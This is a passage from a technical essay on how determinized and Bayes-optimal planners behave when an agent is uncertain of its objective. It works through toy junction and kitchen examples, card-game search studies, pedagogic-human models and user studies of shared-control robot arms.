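At the next step, the belief is still half and half, so the planner does the same calculation and the agent waits again. At every step it plans to wait once and then leave by the right exit, but it waits forever and earns 0. Replanning can often correct for a bad forecast, but it doesn't help here because the agent has no new information.

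Long and colleagues give a similar explanation for PIMC's poor results in artificial games where the last choices have opposite payoffs. The search always finds that the critical decisions come later, so its early moves seem not to matter. At the junction, the agent keeps postponing its choice and never makes it. If the junction closed after three steps, the agent would wait twice, then have to guess, and would earn 0.95³ × 0.5, or about 0.43.

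The other planners do better, though for different reasons:

| Planner | At the start | At the junction | Value calculated at the start | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinized | moves | waits forever | 0.95 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal | moves | asks, then takes the right exit | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Bayes-optimal, if asking is impossible | takes the safe reward | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reward-averaging | takes the safe reward | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
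| Thompson sampling | moves | takes the exit for the goal it drew | 0.95 | 0.475 |

The Bayes-optimal planner values asking at −0.05 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.90, so moving to the junction is worth 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which beats the safe reward of 0.7. The determinized planner's first move was correct, and all of its loss came from what it did afterwards. If asking is impossible, the best option at the junction is a guess worth 0.5, so moving there is worth only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The Bayes-optimal planner then takes the safe reward, while the determinized planner still moves to the junction and waits.

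The reward-averaging planner merges the two goals into a single reward function under which each exit gives a reward of 0.5. It therefore also values the junction at 0.5 and takes the safe reward. It would never ask, because the merged reward function leaves no uncertainty about the goal. As a result, it does 0.155 worse than the Bayes-optimal planner, but it never overestimates the reward it can get.

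Under Thompson sampling, an agent that draws goal A prefers leaving at once by exit A to waiting or asking. It therefore always leaves, and it picks the right exit half the time. On average, it earns less than the safe reward but more than it would by waiting forever. The agent has only one attempt in this example, whereas Thompson sampling is better suited to problems that repeat and let the agent observe its rewards. A wrong guess on the first attempt would then teach it to take the other exit on the second.

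The three values at the start are 0.7, 0.855 and 0.95, in the order the inequality requires. The first difference, 0.155, is the value of being able to ask. The second, 0.095, is the value lost in getting the answer, half to the fee and half to reaching the exit one step later.

### Why the agent waits instead of asking

Asking and waiting both leave the agent at the junction one step later. The determinized planner assumes that the agent will then know its goal in either case, so it assigns no value to the answer. It therefore compares only the penalties for the two actions and chooses to wait, which has none. If waiting had a penalty of 0.06 per step, the planner would value waiting at 0.89 and would ask instead.

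Such planners leave the value of information out of their calculations, and in that sense the common description of them as never gathering information is true. Javdani and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2015 that the result is a system that "never tries to gather information". But the planner may still choose an informative action for other reasons. Hauskrecht points out that a QMDP controller can select investigative actions even in problems where an agent that could see everything would never use them.

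The junction shows how this depends on the options available:

| Options besides the two exits | Determinized planner earns | Bayes-optimal planner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | 0 | 0.855 |
| Wait only | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ask only | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0.7 |

When the determinized planner can ask but cannot wait, it acts optimally by asking, which it values at 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When it can do neither, it moves to the junction and has to guess, which is the ordinary form of strategy fusion in card games.

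Arora and colleagues use the tiger problem to argue that QMDP and hindsight optimization will not ask for information. An agent stands before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the other door gives a reward of 100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that these planners would never listen, because an agent that already knew where the tiger was would have no reason to. But their formula gives listening a score of −1 + 100 = 99 and opening either door a score of 50, so a planner that uses it would listen. The tiger problem is like the junction without the option to wait.

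The paper's second example does show the fault. A drone starts in the middle of a grid of nine cells and looks for a car in one of the other eight. It gains 100 points for reaching the car, loses 1 for each other move, and loses 2 for climbing to see the whole grid. The best plan is to climb first, which scores 96 on average. A drone that uses hindsight optimization at every step scores 34.125.

The drone doesn't climb because the planner scores another first move slightly higher. Climbing scores 96, the same as its real value. Flying to a neighboring cell scores 96.5, because the planner assumes that the drone will know where the car is after that move and will lose little by having started in the wrong direction. The planner therefore uses the step to make progress that might turn out to be useful, and the drone searches blindly. An assistant that starts work on a likely guess when it could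 have asked a question would be making a similar mistake.

The agent can also lose much more by waiting than it could ever gain. Suppose that the agent at the junction cannot ask, and that each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.40. The planner values waiting at −0.40 + 0.95 = 0.55, which is still more than the 0.5 it expects from guessing. The agent therefore waits forever, losing 0.40 at every step. The total discounted loss is 8 measured from the junction, or 7.6 from the start, while the largest possible reward is 1.

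An agent that was confident enough about its goal would leave. If it gives goal A a probability p, exit A is worth p and waiting without a penalty is worth 0.95, so it leaves only if p is above 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.99, p would have to be above 0.99. An agent that cares more about the distant future therefore needs more certainty before it acts, even if it has no prospect of becoming more certain.

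### More samples and later answers

Larger samples do not eliminate strategy fusion in card games, and at the junction they make it worse. A determinized planner that draws one goal afresh at every step is the same as Thompson sampling. It takes the exit for that goal and earns 0.475 on average. With a sample of two, it leaves when both draws agree and waits when they differ, which lowers its average to about 0.45. With ten, all the draws have to agree before an exit looks better than waiting. That happens about once in 500 steps, and by then discounting has removed nearly all of the reward, so the planner earns about 0.02. As the sample grows, the planner's estimates approach the exact average optimal values, and its average reward falls toward 0.

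*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published match to the junction. In its Guessing problem, an agent is in one of two states with equal probability and must guess which. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The agent can also wait, which earns nothing and reveals nothing, and the state switches with probability 0.2 during the wait. The best policy is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at γ, which is at least 0.9 in this problem, so it ranks waiting above both guesses. Unlike the junction, Guessing hides a physical state and has no safe reward and no way to ask, but an agent that followed QMDP would get stuck for the same reason.

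Hauskrecht's fast informed bound can reduce the overestimate by assuming that the agent learns the hidden state with a delay of one step. The bound is never looser than QMDP, and it led to better choices on average in Hauskrecht's test, which simulated a robot navigating a maze of 20 rooms with unreliable movements and sensors. In Guessing, the state may have changed by the time the agent learns it, so the estimated value of waiting falls from γ to 0.8γ, which is still too high.

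A fixed goal removes even that improvement. If the user wanted A one step ago, they still want A now, so knowing the earlier goal is as good as knowing the current one. The fast informed bound therefore gives waiting at the junction a value of 0.95, the same as QMDP. The two methods agree whenever the agent can see everything except a fixed reward hypothesis.

Krale and colleagues propose a tighter bound with a delay of two steps. At the junction, the agent would then have to choose one more action before it learns the goal. Its best choice for that extra step is to wait again, so waiting is now worth 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Asking is still worth 0.90, so the agent would still wait, but by a margin of only 0.0025. Krale and colleagues designed their bounds to speed up a solver that goes on to improve them, not to replace planning over beliefs. The bounds did speed up the solver on a wide range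 of test problems.

### When the fault does no harm

Strategy fusion occurs only when the best later choice differs between hypotheses. If the same exit were right for both goals, the determinized planner would value that exit at 1 and take it immediately. Objectives that differ in other ways don't cause strategy fusion, as long as one course of action is best under all of them. For example, a robot arm in front of two cups can start moving forward before it is clear which cup its user wants.

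The same action has to be best under every hypothesis, and being acceptable under all of them is not enough. Suppose the junction had a third exit that gave a reward of 0.8 whatever the goal. If asking were impossible, the Bayes-optimal planner would take this exit and receive 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The determinized planner would value the exit at 0.8 and waiting at 0.95, so it would still wait forever.

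The fault is also harmless if the agent really does learn the goal before it has to choose. If the user always announced the goal as the agent reached the junction, moving there would be worth exactly the 0.95 that the planner calculates. Javdani and colleagues rely on something close to this, since their user operates a joystick throughout the task and the robot keeps receiving clues without asking.

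The announcement does not have to be certain. Let r be the chance that the user volunteers the goal during any one step of waiting. The real value of waiting until the user speaks is then

V = 0.95 × (r + (1 − r)V), which gives V = 0.95r / (0.05 + 0.95r)

Waiting beats guessing when r is above about 5%, and it beats asking when r is above about 47%. If asking is impossible, moving to the junction and waiting there beats the safe payoff of 0.7 when r is above about 15%. The determinized planner makes the same choices at every value of r, including 0, so it works well with a talkative user but very badly with a silent one. A planner has to take r into account to tell these users apart, and the averaged formula doesn't include r.

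Finally, as in Long and colleagues' card-game tree, an overestimate causes no loss if the agent had no better option. If the agent could neither ask nor wait at the junction, and the safe reward were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the determinized planner would still overvalue moving at 0.95, but moving would be the right choice anyway because its true value would be 0.475. This condition has to hold at every decision. If waiting were allowed again, the first decision would still cause no loss, but the agent would lose everything at the second, where guessing at once would have yielded 0.5 on average.

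## Non-locality when a person knows the objective and the agent does not

Non-locality, the other fault of card programs, only partly applies to agents that are uncertain of their objective. It depends on an informed opponent who steers the game, and an agent that works alone with an unknown reward function has no such opponent. The agent chose its actions without knowing θ, so it learns nothing about θ from having taken them.

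For this agent, the current state and the belief together determine the value of a position. The belief already contains everything that past observations revealed about θ, and V(s, b) depends otherwise only on what can happen from state s onward. An agent at the junction with a 50-50 belief has the same prospects whether it arrived one step ago or ten, and regardless of which options it rejected on the way.

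An assistance game again has an informed player. The person knows θ, and their actions help determine which positions the robot faces. The person wants the robot to succeed, but their choices still depend on θ, which the robot can't see.

### What a handover reveals

This example is original, but its structure follows the card-game tree that Long and colleagues use to explain non-locality. The kitchen robot's user wants either soup or curry, with equal probability, and can cook only soup. The user acts first and can either finish the meal alone, which produces soup, or hand over to the robot, with a penalty of 0.1 for lost time. After a handover, the robot makes one of the two dishes and the game ends. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one −1.

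| How the meal ends | User wants soup | User wants curry |
|---|---|---|
| User makes soup alone | 1 | −1 |
| User hands over, robot makes soup | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| User hands over, robot makes curry | −1.1 | 0.9 |

If the user hands over, a determinized planner that samples from its original belief finds that each dish is right half the time, so it picks at random. But a user who wants soup gets 1 by cooking alone and at most 0.9 by handing over, so they would have cooked. A user who wants curry gets −1 by cooking alone, but would average −0.1 by handing over even if the robot picked at random. Only a user who wants curry hands over, so the robot should make curry.

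A robot that does so earns 0.95 on average across the two cases, compared with 0.45 for one that picks at random. The planner's only mistake is to give half the weight to a user who would never have handed over. Strategy fusion does not contribute to this loss, because the robot makes only one decision and the planner averages its results correctly.

Suppose everything else stays the same, but the user burns soup, so cooking alone is worth −1 whichever dish they want. If they still expect the robot to pick at random, they hand over in both cases, because −0.1 is better than −1. The robot now learns nothing from the handover, and the two dishes really are equally good.

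In both versions, the robot starts with the same belief and chooses between the same two dishes, with the same payoffs. The versions differ only in an option that the user declined, which lies outside the robot's search.

### Updating the belief from the person's actions

The solution is to apply Bayes' rule to the user's action. Suppose the user takes the worse option 5% of the time by mistake. If they can cook soup, they hand over with probability 0.95 when they want curry and 0.05 when they want soup. A handover therefore raises the robot's probability that the user wants curry from 0.5 to 0.95. Making curry is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and making soup is worth −0.90. If the user would burn soup, they hand over with probability 0.95 whichever dish they want, so the robot's probability stays at 0.5.

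The declined option affects the calculation through these probabilities, because how likely a handover is depends on what else the user could have done. Once the belief includes that evidence, the state and the belief again determine the value of the position. Goodman (2019) describes a similar repair for game search in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*. The program keeps the guesses that fit each move and starts its next search from those.

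This works if the person follows a fixed policy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who picks ingredients based only on the recipe they want and what is already prepared. The robot can treat this person as part of its environment, as in the reduction to a single-agent problem.

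*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on this principle. The assistant models the person as someone who plans for both of them and sometimes describes part of the plan aloud. If the person asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys, the assistant considers which goals would explain both the request and the person's movements. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to use those words for each possible plan. In tests on grid puzzles and simulated household tasks, the assistant was more accurate and more helpful than one that took instructions literally.

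The assistant must update only on the person's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some earlier methods also treated the assistant's own actions as evidence. An assistant that has stood still so far might then infer that the person's goal requires no help, even though it stood still because of its own policy, which does not depend on that goal.

A better belief does not remove strategy fusion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant still chooses its actions with QMDP after updating its belief, so such an assistant could interpret a handover correctly and still wait forever at the junction.

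### When the person adapts to the robot

People can also anticipate how a robot will interpret them. When they do, the probability of each human action depends on what the robot plans to do.

Suppose the user who burns soup learns that the robot always makes curry after a handover. If they want soup, they now do better alone, with −1 instead of −1.1, so they hand over only when they want curry. The handover is informative again, although the payoffs have not changed. If the robot always made soup, a handover would mean that the user wanted soup. Either habit gives an average payoff of −0.05, slightly better than the −0.1 from picking at random.

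A robot's habit can also prevent it from seeing evidence against that habit. If the robot always makes soup and the user can cook soup themselves, the user never hands over to the robot. The robot then never sees the handover that might have led it to reconsider, and the average reward is 0 when it could be 0.95.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person's best response to a learning robot can differ from what an expert would do alone. In their office-supplies game, the person makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. An expert working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person therefore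 loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In the game's equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, the two plans give the same reward, where 51 = 92(1 − θ). An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly ½.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call such a person pedagogic, meaning that they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A robot that expects this and interprets the actions accordingly is pragmatic. The person in their model chooses an action a with probability

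P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and Q is the reward the team can expect after that action. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, Q does not depend on the robot's belief b, because the person ignores the robot. In this setting Q does depend on b, which makes the calculation circular. The probability of each action depends on Q, Q depends on how the belief will change, and the change in belief depends on the probability of each action. Fisac and colleagues work backward from the end of the task and, at every step, look for values that are consistent with each other.

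In one simulation, the person wants soup but the robot starts out expecting salad, which needs spinach. When the person waits at one point, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that expects the person to ignore it sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe.

With four recipes and a fairly reliable person (β = 5), the pragmatic and pedagogic pair succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the pair using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the person's choices were very noisy (β = 1), the rates fell to only 29% and 24%.

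Malik and colleagues found similar behavior in a game about making a sandwich or tomato soup. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn for someone working alone, but here it lets the robot rule out soup. They also found a faster way to solve these games. Each candidate plan for the robot specifies its response to every human action, so a program can calculate the person's best reply directly instead of searching every rule the person might follow. With three recipes, this was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method, which ran out of memory with four.

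More than one consistent solution may exist. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Matching the colors and reversing them both work, as long as the person and the robot follow the same rule. The right response to the blue button therefore depends on what the robot would do if the person pressed the red one. Similarly, in Cazenave and Ventos's card-game tree, the best move at one position depends on play at another position that cannot be reached from it. The robot or player has to plan its responses together, whether the other side uses this dependence to help, as a partner does, or to harm, as an opponent does.

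### Why teaching disappears in a determinized world

In each game that a determinized planner imagines, the robot already knows the goal, so the person has nothing to teach.

Suppose the user who burns soup can also ring a bell when handing over. Ringing reduces the reward by another 0.05 and has no effect on the food. If both sides understand that the bell means curry, the team earns 0.9 when the user wants soup and 0.85 when they want curry, for an average of 0.875. Without the bell, the team averages −0.1 if the robot picks at random.

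The planner never finds this use of the bell. If the robot knew the user wanted curry, ringing would only lower the reward from 0.9 to 0.85, and the same is true of soup. The imagined user therefore never rings deliberately, and rings by mistake equally often whichever dish they want. When the real user rings, the planner's belief stays at 50% for each dish, and the robot picks at random.

Goodman found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Suppose Ann sees that Ben has a red two he could usefully play. An existing search method fills in Ann's hidden cards with guesses but keeps Ben's real cards in the simulation, so the simulated Ben can play the red two whether or not Ann gives him a hint. The search therefore rates hints as useless.

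Goodman identifies this as strategy fusion in the model of the other player. The program's simulated Ben makes choices that depend on cards he cannot see, just as an imagined robot makes choices that depend on a goal it does not know. Whenever the search reaches Ben's turn, Goodman's program draws a new guess at his hand, using only the information available to him. It won a Hanabi competition in 2018.

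Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep part of the teaching by assuming that the robot will know the goal only after the person's current move. They test this on a task where a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner has one left to place. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, which needs one beside it and one on top.

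Consider a literal robot, one that assumes the person ignores it. It expects someone who wants the wide shape to place a block beside the stack, and someone who wants the tall shape to choose either place with equal probability. If it starts with a probability p for the wide shape, then seeing a block beside the stack raises this to

2p / (1 + p)

The probability rises only from 0.2 to ⅓. The robot still expects the tall shape, so it puts its block on top. If the person had put theirs on top, the robot would have put its block beside the stack, which also completes the tall shape. When p is below ⅓, a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it.

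A pragmatic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to place their block on top of the stack, because even a literal robot would then know where to put the last block. If the person places their block beside the stack instead, the pragmatic robot concludes that they want the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Sending this signal takes no extra moves, because the shape the person wants needs a block there anyway.

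In games like this one, the robot actually knows the goal after one move, so the determinized values are exact from then on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to find an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and signaling carries no penalty. The bell does not meet the second condition, because ringing it carries a penalty of 0.05. The paper leaves for future work the case where a signal fits several goals and might take several moves to interpret.

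### When the model of the person is wrong

All these inferences depend on a model of how the person behaves. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example in which a robot watches someone take a paved path and has to infer whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

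If a literal robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees the person stay on the pavement, it raises that probability to ⅔. A pragmatic robot with the same starting odds becomes certain, which is unjustified if the person was just walking and not trying to teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that misreading a literal person as a teacher can never work out better than misreading a teacher as a literal person. The four combinations always rank in this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

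1. a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person
2. a literal robot with a pedagogic person
3. a literal robot with a literal person
4. a pragmatic robot with a literal person.

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with that person as a literal robot would. Second, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because the pedagogic person chooses actions with that robot in mind. Third, the literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a pragmatic robot would.

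The block task follows this order. If 20% of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this, the chance of building the right one is:

| Robot | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 100% | 60% |
| Literal | 80% | 80% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape place their block beside the stack, and the robot then builds the wide one. The theorem does not imply that the literal robot is better overall, and in this task the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of the people are pedagogic.

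Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people, who moved through a grid with safe and dangerous colors. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The literal robot identified the safe colors slightly more accurately than the other robot even from people trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

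One explanation is that some people who were asked to teach did not behave as the pedagogic model predicts. The pedagogic model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

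Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong. The block task partly supports this. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, whatever they do, while the pragmatic robot fails only people who could have got the tall shape by placing their block on top. But people can use that control only if they know how the robot will interpret them, and the evidence from real people still slightly favors the literal robot.

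Malik and colleagues also simulated mismatches. A robot that expected the person to teach made the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the person did. When the person ignored the robot, it succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and 40% if not. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach when they work with a robot, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

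Assuming that people are perfectly rational can also make a robot harder to teach. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. The robot learned best when it expected the person to be somewhat unreliable. It learned nothing if it expected random behavior. If it expected perfect behavior, many different reward functions predicted the same route, so the robot couldn't use that route to distinguish between them.

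A model that predicts people's actions more accurately does not always help the robot infer their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations of two goals and three actions:

| Goal | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 times | once | never |
| B | never | 2 times | 4 times |

Only action 2 is ambiguous. An accurate model says that people take it a third of the time under either goal, so a robot that starts with even odds stays at even odds. A less accurate model says that people with goal B take it two-thirds of the time, so the robot gives B a probability of ⅔. That happens to match the data, in which two of the three people who took action 2 had goal B. The probability the robot gives to the correct goals in all nine cases is therefore 0.148 with the inaccurate model and 0.125 with the accurate one. (The paper prints the first figure with an extra factor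 of ⅔, which would reverse the result.)

The accurate model does worse here because the robot's starting belief is wrong. Goal B is twice as common as goal A in the data, and the inaccurate model happens to compensate for the error in the starting belief. If the robot started with the right proportions, the accurate model would score 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. The example is therefore a reason to check the starting belief as well as the model of the person, rather than to prefer inaccurate models.

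The robot can also be uncertain about its model of the person. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) designed an assistant that suggests actions and learns from whether the person accepts them. Someone who rejects good advice may want something else or may misunderstand the problem. The assistant therefore keeps a joint belief over the person's reward function and biases, and updates it after each response. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it did better than an assistant that ignored biases.

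The assistant still needs a model of which biases are possible and how each affects behavior. De Peuter and Kaski also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a person's biases cannot always be distinguished from their goals by behavior alone. More observations may then leave the assistant just as unsure whether the person rejected its advice by mistake or because they wanted something else.

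## When averaging over hypotheses works well

Programs that average over guessed deals have reached expert level in bridge and skat, even though the method has both faults. To explain this success, Long and colleagues proposed that a few measurable properties of a game determine how much harm the faults do. Two of these properties have rough counterparts for an agent uncertain of its objective, and they help explain why the determinized planner does well in some experiments with robots and simulated assistants.

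### Three properties of a game

Finding strategy fusion and non-locality directly in a large game is hard, because it requires the correct solution. Long and colleagues instead chose three properties that a program can estimate by playing random moves until the game ends:

- Leaf correlation is the probability that the options for the last move all lead to the same result. When it is low, a player can nearly always change the result, even very late in the game.
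- Bias is the probability that the game favors one particular player.
- The disambiguation factor describes how fast a player's information set shrinks during play. It is 0 if the player never directly learns anything about the hidden facts, and 1 if the player learns all of them immediately.

They then built artificial games in which they could set each property. The games are eight moves deep, and two players take turns choosing between two moves. Each player starts in one of eight private "worlds", like a hand of cards the other player cannot see, so there are 64 combinations. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

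The final positions come in pairs, with one position for each option at the last move. The leaf correlation is the probability that both options have the same result, and the bias is the probability that this shared result is a win for the first player. Otherwise one option wins and the other loses. The disambiguation factor is the probability that each of a player's information sets splits in half when that player is about to move. Each half can then split again with the same probability.

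Long and colleagues generated 10,000 games for each combination of settings. PIMC played each game twice, once from each side, against a player that followed a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A player that moved at random faced the same opponent, to show how much of PIMC's score came from skill.

When leaf correlation was low, PIMC lost the most to the equilibrium player and had its smallest advantage over random play. In these games, the critical choices come at the end, where PIMC assumes the player will know the right answer. Bias had a smaller effect. When leaf correlation was medium or low, PIMC did somewhat better in games that strongly favored one side.

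The effect of disambiguation on PIMC's performance depends on what PIMC is compared with. PIMC lost the most to the equilibrium player at middle values of the disambiguation factor, and less in games where the players learned almost nothing. But random play also did fairly well in those games, because luck mattered so much that even the equilibrium player could do little to improve its position. PIMC's advantage over random play was small in these games and grew as the players learned faster.

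When the factor was between 0.7 and 0.9, low leaf correlation helped PIMC. The players soon had perfect information, as PIMC assumes, and low correlation made it more likely that a win was still available by then.

### Skat, hearts and poker

Long and colleagues measured the same properties in 10,000 games of each of the three types of skat and in 3,000 games of hearts, another trick-taking game. Leaf correlation ranged from 0.8 to nearly 1, and disambiguation was about 0.6. Bias varied more, depending on the cards. In artificial games with properties similar to skat's, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium player and scored about 0.4 more than random play.

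About 15% of skat games are still undecided when three tricks remain, and these endings are small enough to solve, which allows a direct check of PIMC's play. In 3,000 of them, PIMC lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal through mistakes. Spread over all deals, that is 0.063 points, or about 11 points in a tournament of 180 deals. Luck matters far more, since the standard deviation of a player's tournament score is 778 points.

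The solving method usually seems to find the best play in a three-player game, but it is not guaranteed to. The test also covers only the last three tricks, so it does not measure what PIMC loses through earlier mistakes.

Poker is very different from skat because players reveal no cards until the end. Long and colleagues tested Kuhn poker, a tiny version in which two players each receive one card from a deck of three. Its disambiguation factor is 0, and its leaf correlation and bias are both 0.5. The table shows average winnings, in bets per game:

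| Player | Against an equilibrium player | Against the opponent that exploits it best |
|---|---|---|
| PIMC, moving first | −0.056 | −0.083 |
| PIMC, moving second | 0.056 | −0.166 |
| Random, moving first | −0.161 | −0.417 |
| Random, moving second | −0.130 | −0.500 |

With perfect play on both sides, the second player wins 0.056 from the first. PIMC therefore did as well as possible against the equilibrium player, but an opponent that knew how it played could turn its gain of 0.056 into a loss of 0.166. The artificial games used only equilibrium opponents, so they may understate how badly PIMC can do. Long and colleagues named this as an open question.

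Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, measured the three properties in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a collectible card game with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states at the start of a battle. All three measurements favored PIMC. Rubin's program samples possible cards for the opponent, simulates one reply in each sample, and picks the plan for its turn with the best average score.

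The PIMC program won 51.35% of 10,000 battles against ByteRL, the game's champion program, while the same neural network without search won only 26.8%. Averaging explains only part of that gain, because the search also lets the program compare complete plans for its turn. Rubin then trained opponents to exploit each program. They won about 90% of games against ByteRL, which does not search, but only 62% and 69% against two versions of the PIMC program. So a program that uses PIMC is not always easier to exploit than one that doesn't.

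### What the properties mean for an uncertain objective

The disambiguation factor is the easiest property to translate, though the translation given here does not come from the literature. If two goals are equally likely, a single split of the agent's information set is enough to identify the true one. The factor then equals r, the chance that the user volunteers the goal during any one step.

A factor of 0.6, as in skat, would correspond to a talkative user. With such a user, the agent at the junction would get about 0.92 from waiting, slightly more than the 0.90 from asking, so the determinized planner would be right to wait. A factor of 0, as in poker, would correspond to a silent user, and the planner would wait forever.

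In skat, every card played reveals something, whoever plays it. A robot, however, learns about its objective from its own actions only when they prompt a response from the user, so the length of the task alone does not determine how much it will learn.

Leaf correlation is harder to translate because it compares the last moves within one world, whereas strategy fusion depends on whether different worlds require different moves. In the artificial games, each pair of final positions gets its results at random, so when the last move matters in two worlds, those worlds require different moves about half the time.

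Reward hypotheses can be much more alike. If exit A were right for both goals, leaf correlation would be 0, but the determinized planner would lose nothing.

A better counterpart is how far the hypotheses agree about the best late choice. Rubin's version of leaf correlation comes closer to this, because it plays out two sampled worlds and checks whether the same player wins in both. But two worlds can have the same winner and still require different moves. A more direct measure is how much the agent would gain by learning its goal just before its last choice:

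Σ b(θ) × (max over a of R(a; θ)) − max over a of Σ b(θ) R(a; θ)

At the junction, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the wrong exit had a reward of 0.88 instead of 0, this would be only 1 − 0.94 = 0.06.

In a short game, such a small disagreement can do little harm. If the planner never overestimates a position by more than 0.06, no single decision can lose more than 0.06. But in a task without a deadline, the losses can add up. Even if the wrong exit gives a reward of 0.88, the planner values waiting at 0.95 and guessing at 0.94, so it waits forever. It gives up a reward worth 0.94 to avoid a mistake that would have reduced its reward by 0.12. It would leave at once only if the wrong exit gave more than 0.9.

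For the same reason, one reassuring result from the artificial games does not carry over to an agent that is uncertain of its objective. PIMC lost relatively little to the equilibrium player when nobody learned anything. With a silent user, however, the determinized planner earns 0 at the junction, where asking is worth 0.90 and guessing is worth 0.5. The artificial games also reveal hidden facts at a rate that does not depend on the players' moves, so they don't measure what a planner loses by failing to ask. Bias has no clear counterpart because the agent has no opponent.

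### Robot arms that help before they know the goal

An agent that averages over hypotheses should do well if the same early actions suit all of its possible goals and the user reveals the actual goal before those goals require different actions. The shared-control tasks on which Javdani and colleagues tested hindsight optimization meet both conditions.

In these tasks, a robot arm adds its own movements to those a person makes with a joystick. For each possible goal, the robot calculates how long it would take to finish the task alone if that were the true goal. It then moves in the direction that reduces the average of these estimates, and repeats the calculation 50 times a second.

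The rival method was Dragan and Srinivasa's predict-then-act system. It identifies the most likely goal and helps only when its confidence in that goal is high enough.

#### Grasping objects

Javdani and colleagues first compared the two methods in 2015, with 10 people who all had experience in robotics. Each person used each method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimization, they finished faster and moved the joysticks less.

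But they did not like it more. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they would like to use it, they gave it an average of 4.1, compared with 4.9 for the rival, though the difference was not statistically significant. They did feel significantly more in control with the rival. People who preferred the rival had often steered against the robot's movements, and one disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own".

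#### Picking up food

The 2017 paper adds a study in which 23 able-bodied participants used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, so participants had to switch between three modes to move and turn the fork. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, predict-then-act, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

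With hindsight optimization, participants succeeded more often, finished faster, switched modes less and moved the joystick less than with direct control or the rival method. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never switched modes. An average attempt took 18.5 seconds.

The fork has to point down no matter which bite the person wants, and turning it is the hardest part of the task. Hindsight optimization started helping with this immediately. The competing method usually could not predict which bite the person wanted until the person had already turned the fork, so it took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping and helped for only 31% of the time.

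This time, participants ranked hindsight optimization above the rival method. They did not rank it significantly differently from direct control, which gave them the strongest feeling of control. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but some participants complained that it ignored their choice of food.

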